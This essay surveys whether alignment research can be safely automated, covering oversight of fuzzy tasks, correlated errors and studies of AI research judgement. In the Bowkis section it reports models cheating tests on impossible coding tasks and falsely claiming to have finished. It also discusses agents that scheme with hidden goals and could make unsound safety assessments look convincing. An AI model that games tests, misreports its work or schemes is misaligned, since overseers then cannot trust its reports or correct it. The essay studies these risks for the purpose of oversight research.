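Some tasks have no agreed criterion of success. If a laboratory can fund only one of two projects on detecting dishonest models, experienced researchers may disagree about which is more promising. They might still disagree even if both projects were completed, because they value different results. Peer review has the same problem. In Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers, two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct. They agreed only 60% of the time on how significant it was, though that question had three possible answers instead of two.

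A long project can reach a wrong result without containing any single mistake for a critic to find. For example, an agent that measures how often a new model lies has to decide which conversations to include, what counts as a lie, which failed runs to discard and which graph to show. If it makes six such choices, each defensible but each lowering the measured rate by 10%, the final figure is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of what neutral choices would have given.

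Some tasks have clear outcomes that come too late to be useful for training critics. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a business strategy in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Whether a strategy made money is eventually clear, but anyone training a critic of business strategies would wait years for each label and collect very few.

Other tests are too dangerous to run. Giving a new drug to a patient is the most direct way to find out whether it is deadly, but the patient dies if it is. A petri dish test is safe but may not predict the drug's effect in a person.

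A decision can also require combining many related findings into one verdict. A company might have forty sound studies of a new model and still not know whether they justify a release, because that depends on how far the studies share the same weaknesses.

Finally, a correct argument may be impossible for any human to follow. A model trained on the records of a million training runs might correctly predict that a safety method will fail on the next one, without being able to explain why in human terms.

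| Obstacle | Example | What the bug-finding trials had |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed criterion | Choosing which of two honesty projects to fund | A known bug that raters could recognize from a description |
| Errors spread over a long project | Six small choices that each flatter a result | One bug in one short program |
| Truth that arrives too late | Whether a ten-year business plan will pay | A description of the bug before the review began |
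| Tests too dangerous to run | Releasing a superintelligence to see whether it is hostile | Code that reviewers could run |
| Many findings, one verdict | Whether forty studies justify a release | A separate question about each program |
| Arguments no human can follow | A sound prediction without a reason people understand | Python that paid reviewers could read |

One task can have several of these obstacles, and a safety verdict on a system far more capable than people could have all six. Researchers can do more about some obstacles than others. If the only problem is that the correct answer arrives late, they can test a critic on old cases whose outcomes are now known. This approach may not work when experts share no criterion for a correct answer, because it needs an outcome to check the critic against.

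### Anthropic's work on hard fuzzy tasks

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported that Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 without much progress. Leike did not really know why, but the team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for did not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques could not improve the results.

Critiques and debates both give the judge more reasoning to consider, which may be useless on some tasks. For example, people can label which of two jokes is funnier, but a page of analysis probably won't help them choose. If Anthropic's labelled tasks were like this, its experiments would have failed whether or not the methods work on tasks such as reviewing a research plan. Leike's guess is therefore fairly hopeful about the methods, but he published no data with it.

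For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique on several points, including how central its target was and how successfully it attacked it. The researchers asked models to rate the same critiques and measured how often a model put two critiques of the same argument in the wrong order, giving more weight to worse mistakes. The best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

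Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. Most of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. The models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Their explanation differs from Leike's, however. They believe longer reasoning can help on such questions, but suspect that models learn to reason mostly on mathematics and code, in a way that doesn't carry over to these questions. Researchers need different test tasks if Leike's guess is right, but if theirs is right, the tasks are fine and the models need different training.

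One of their examples makes the second explanation plausible. An argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, after working through every category on the rating form without checking whether the objection was correct.

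A better critique is that the moral claim is in the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1, so a little more thought of the right kind evidently helps here.

Philosophers have not settled whether moral conclusions can follow from facts, but three of them agreed on which critique of this argument fails. Their agreement supports the claim by Cooper and colleagues that on conceptual questions it is easier to judge an argument, especially next to the arguments it answers, than to judge the conclusion. If the claim is right, an overseer could make good use of critiques on some tasks that have no ground truth. The dataset is weaker evidence of how often experts agree in general, because Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and most of the others rated far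 fewer.

### Leike's way around the problem

Leike's plan only requires a model about as good at alignment research as people are, so his optimism does not depend on solving hard fuzzy tasks soon. People can read the model's work because it is in their own field. And if people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, a model that matches them at research could too.

Leike also thinks that much of the research can be made measurable. Weak-to-strong experiments already have a metric, called "performance gap recovered." Anthropic measures the alignment of released models with automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into bad behavior and a third grades the conversation. Where no measure exists, researchers could write a rubric, let models optimize their work against it, and revise the rubric until it is hard to exploit.

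That leaves research taste, the sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Leike suggested that if models lack it, researchers could write training examples of good taste. They could also let models try a great many ideas, most of them dull, and filter the findings afterwards, or have models replicate the most interesting results many times. Even if all of this failed, Leike expected large gains from automating the engineering, since alignment researchers spend very little of their working time on decisions based on taste.

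There was already some evidence of such gains in January 2026. Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, and models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the team's brainstorming interview for job applicants. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

These workarounds would help with only some of the six obstacles. Replication removes errors due to chance, but not errors that recur in the same direction every time. Improving a rubric requires someone to notice that bad work has scored well, and whether people can do that is in question.

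The small share of time spent on judgement is also less reassuring than it sounds. If judgement takes 5% of a researcher's week and models take over the other 95%, the researcher can direct up to twenty times as many projects. But they would also make up to twenty times as many judgement calls, with no time left for the hands-on work that used to reveal which calls were wrong.

### Research that looks right

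Bowkis and colleagues set aside sabotage by assuming that the AI agents doing the research have no hidden goals. They consider a process in which each generation of agents helps people study the safety of the next. At each step, people and agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They worry that this assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong, so that people release a dangerous system in good faith.

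They describe two ways this could happen. In an output-level failure, a piece of research is wrong and its reviewers miss the error. AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones, partly because they are unfamiliar. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to check the file name. Training on reviewers' approval adds to the problem, for the reasons given in the discussion of training against a critic.

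Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures as signs of what may come. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures don't show how often models mislead people on tasks not known to be impossible, or that a dishonest claim about a fuzzy task would get past a reviewer.

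In an aggregation-level failure, every piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty, but people combine the pieces wrongly. In the paper's example, ten studies each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, and together they seem to make scheming very unlikely. But all ten may depend on the same false theory of how agents behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that scheming starts out as likely as not. An honest agent always passes each study's test, while a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten with probability

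(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

so after ten passes the probability of scheming is about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the tests detect nothing and every agent passes. A schemer then passes all ten with probability

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability of scheming after ten passes is

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9.2%

This is more than ninety times the first estimate, although none of the ten papers contains a mistake. Ten thousand more papers of the same kind would lower this figure only to about 9.1%. Reducing the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1% would lower the figure to about 1.1%.

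A critic that reviewed the papers one at a time, as critics did in most of the trials, could make no mistakes and still leave the overall estimate wrong. A useful critic would have to notice the assumption the papers share and challenge it. A critic could in principle do this, and one that can read hundreds of papers at once might do it better than a person, but none of the bug-finding trials measured anything similar.

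Real cases are harder than this one because the shared assumptions may be unknown. They can come from the agents' training, the reviewers' biases or the methods of the whole field, and they can stop being true. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that relied on this being impossible becomes unreliable at once. Choosing a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then depend on the judgement of whoever chose them.

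Bowkis and colleagues add that existing oversight methods were not designed for this. In debate, a false answer leads to a false step that the judge can inspect, but the ten papers contain no false step. An overseer judging them has to combine many probabilities that depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no protocol that does so satisfactorily.

### The exchange over correlated errors

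Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's four authors, had raised some of these points in a comment under Leike's post, which he also posted on a forum for AI safety researchers. Pfau argued that science is trustworthy because different groups work independently, make different mistakes and criticize each other, rather than because individual scientists have excellent judgement. If one model or a few closely related models do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, with nobody left to catch it.

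Leike agreed this was a concern, but expected a period in which models do more and more of the work while people still evaluate the important results. People could then notice the shared errors and prompt the models differently.

Pfau also argued that judgement is not a separate part of research that people can inspect. A model that writes new code makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and checking them all is impractical. Leike replied that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much, but conceded that getting better performance on fuzzy tasks was one of the biggest weak points in the plan and hoped that more people would work on it.

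The last disagreement was about whether models' judgement will get worse as the models become more capable. Pfau noted that human examples currently teach models what a clear graph or a good explanation looks like. No such examples exist beyond the level of human work, so training will depend more on people's preferences, which are a less reliable guide. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, makes the related point that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

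Leike answered that a human-level researcher does not have to go far beyond human ability, so Anthropic can collect examples from its own alignment researchers. The automated researcher would then have to work out how to go much further. Carlsmith gives a reason this approach may not be easy. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback.

Pfau responded that the models may become too good in ways nobody can explain. Experienced scientists develop a sense for promising ideas that they find hard to put into words. A model that produces many papers' worth of research in a week could develop a much richer one. People would have to either let it choose the direction of research for reasons they can't assess, or overrule it and lose much of the benefit. Reading a human-level researcher's work, which Leike argued people can do, would not help much if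 the most important part of that work were a hunch.

Peer review offers some evidence that different AI models make the same criticisms more often than different people do. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, each pair from two different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same objection to the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs from different AI models, but in only about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. The models came from three companies, so a second opinion from another company's model may be less independent than one would hope.

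Part of the difference arises because the AI reviews had about four criticisms each and the human reviews about nine. Two reviews that make the same four criticisms produce 4 matches among 16 pairs, or 25%, while two that make the same nine produce 9 among 81, or 11%. Length doesn't explain the whole difference, since the AI reviews' 21% is close to their expected maximum and the human reviews' 3% is far below theirs.

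The overlap between AI reviewers means that a second one adds less than a second human reviewer would. All three models together raised only 46% of the points that the human reviewers did. The overlap need not come from shared errors, since two good reviewers may both find the most serious flaw.

The study also partly supports Leike's reply. A human criticism matched an AI criticism in only about 5% of pairs, so a person and a model reviewing together cover much more than two models do. This works as long as people can still evaluate the research.

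### When the decisive experiment is unsafe

Science has often recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed it. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin (2026) argues that alignment research may not be corrected this way. Griffin describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to collect.

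For many commercial tasks, a developer can move along this trade-off gradually. It can have a model trade shares with imaginary money, then with real money, and eventually have it raise the value of a whole company by any legal means. The risk grows at each stage, but even a careless company could survive several failures and learn from each. Fuzzy tasks can get feedback this way too. A document on company culture may eventually affect profits, even though nobody can say exactly what makes one good.

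The same is true of research that makes models more capable. It is hard to say whether an idea is good, but researchers can eventually tell from benchmark scores whether it worked. The direct test of alignment research would be to release a superintelligence that may be misaligned and see what happens. The safe substitutes include asking human evaluators whether the research looks good, which Bowkis and colleagues warn against. Griffin therefore thinks that AI could speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, and that automated alignment could fail for this reason even if alignment is solvable.

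The objections from Bowkis, Pfau and Griffin are not independent evidence, because Pfau co-wrote the paper and its acknowledgements credit Griffin with contributing substantially to its core content.

According to Griffin, the argument depends on how much we can learn about superhuman systems from today's experiments and on whether models will improve smoothly or in jumps. If progress is smooth, people can safely test each method on a model only slightly weaker than the one they are worried about, and the results are nearly as good as those from testing the stronger model directly. If a new model differs sharply from the last, results from the weaker model may not apply to it when people most need them to.

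Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research, which helps to locate the disagreement. In the first, researchers try to improve a single number. The second resembles ordinary science, where researchers have to interpret results but can test their interpretations with further experiments. The third, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, includes philosophy and forecasts of the far future. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and they can't run an experiment afterwards to find out who was right.

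Carlsmith expects that people can evaluate most empirical alignment research about as well as they evaluate biology or physics, where experts agree on a great deal. Companies will also want AI to do research in those fields, so they have a commercial reason to solve the same evaluation problems. But the solution could come too late if AI learns to improve AI before it learns to do good biology.

Conceptual alignment research includes working out what could go wrong and deciding whether the evidence for a system's safety is sufficient. Carlsmith worries more about evaluating this kind of research than other kinds. A large team of untrained online workers would probably review a string theory paper poorly, however carefully the work was divided into small tasks, and experts might be in the same position with superhuman research.

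Like Leike, Carlsmith does not think people have to start there. He is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy model at the level of the best human researchers requires mostly the kind of empirical work people already do. Such models could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, which would help people evaluate the conceptual work.

But Carlsmith accepts that the safety case for even this first model is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement of risk. Carlsmith and Bowkis come closest to direct disagreement over this task. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to do most of it themselves, while Bowkis and colleagues think people's judgement on it is systematically flawed. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, postponing the other conceptual questions does not avoid the problem, because the first decision to trust an AI researcher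 already depends on that judgement.

### Tests on finished research

The dispute is partly empirical, and Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that provide known answers for work that is normally hard to judge. The most promising experiments use research completed after a model's training data ends. Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a completed project and compare how well it continues the work with how well people do. Another test would have non-experts use an agent to try to solve a problem that experts have since solved.

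They also suggest tests aimed at their two failure types. In one, a team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would look for them with AI assistance. This would be the CriticGPT trial on a much larger scale. In another, agents would forecast groups of related events. For example, an agent that treated ten airlines' chances of losing money as independent would badly underestimate the chance that all ten lose money at once, because a rise in fuel prices would hurt them all.

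Several groups have tried the simpler test of predicting the results of AI experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of competing ideas from papers and asked models which idea had performed better. At least one idea in each pair appeared after the training cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1. Ordinary models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and allowed to search older papers was right 77% of the time.

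To compare the system with people, the team recruited 25 experts and used 45 of the pairs. The system got 29 pairs right (64%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 (49%), a difference of only seven pairs. When the team counted just the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, the experts got 27. The result is still striking because these researchers were judging ideas in their own fields, and together they did no better than chance.

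However, the system would be of limited use to an overseer. It did well when Wen and colleagues trained it to give only the answer, but its accuracy fell to about 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. They suspect that the reasoning it learned from was unsound. The accurate version gave a verdict without reasons, which a person can accept or reject but cannot examine like a critique.

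Newer models do better without special training, though on a different task. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict the effects of 269 changes to machine-learning programs on the programs' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. The R² between its predictions and the actual results was 0.49, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how experts would have done.

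More reasoning helped the three strongest models in that study. The R² for Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. This is relevant to Leike's guess because it suggests that, at least with current models, reasoning does help on some labelled tasks that require research judgement. The models also showed no sign of favoring their own ideas, which is mildly encouraging for plans in which a model reviews its own work.

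According to *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), giving models the records of past experiments can improve their rankings of new ones more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort. Records from three projects reduced the loss from choosing inferior experiments in a fourth by 78%. This supports Leike's suggestion that models can learn taste from examples, but the examples in these records each came with a measured result.

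*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the design of experiments instead of predictions about them. Models and human experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results for eight machine-learning problems, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The study compared how much computing time each needed to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

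So a model can already outdo experts at a part of research that people often describe as taste. But the problems were chosen to be easy to verify, and every participant could see a reliable score after each attempt. When the researchers hid the score and their scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with four problems, and the experts had kept their scores, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people under equal conditions. Still, we would expect such a drop if models' research judgement depended partly on frequent, clear feedback.

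Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure how much results varied by chance. The best human participants measured this first, and later ignored single improvements smaller than that variation. A critic with Claude's habit might mistake a lucky result for a discovery. TasteVal did not test the choice of which problems to work on, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste.

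The closest thing to the CriticGPT trial on a fuzzy task is still the comparison by Kim and colleagues. GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewers on a combined measure, but other scientists' opinions had to serve as the ground truth. The dataset of conceptual arguments can't settle the matter either. Its model-written critiques are weaker overall, but Cooper and colleagues chose many of them because AI judges had disagreed about them, so they are a poor sample of what models usually write.

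Finished research would be a better answer key than opinion, but it contains only what researchers believe they have settled. Someone who compiled such a test from the physics of 1880 would have marked a critic wrong for doubting the luminiferous aether, which the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 helped to discredit. Waiting longer for results to settle creates another problem, because newer models will have been trained on text about them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models, whose training data includes fewer of the settled results. Tests on those models could show which kinds of training carry over to fuzzy work, but they would provide less evidence about the strongest critics, the ones people would rely on.
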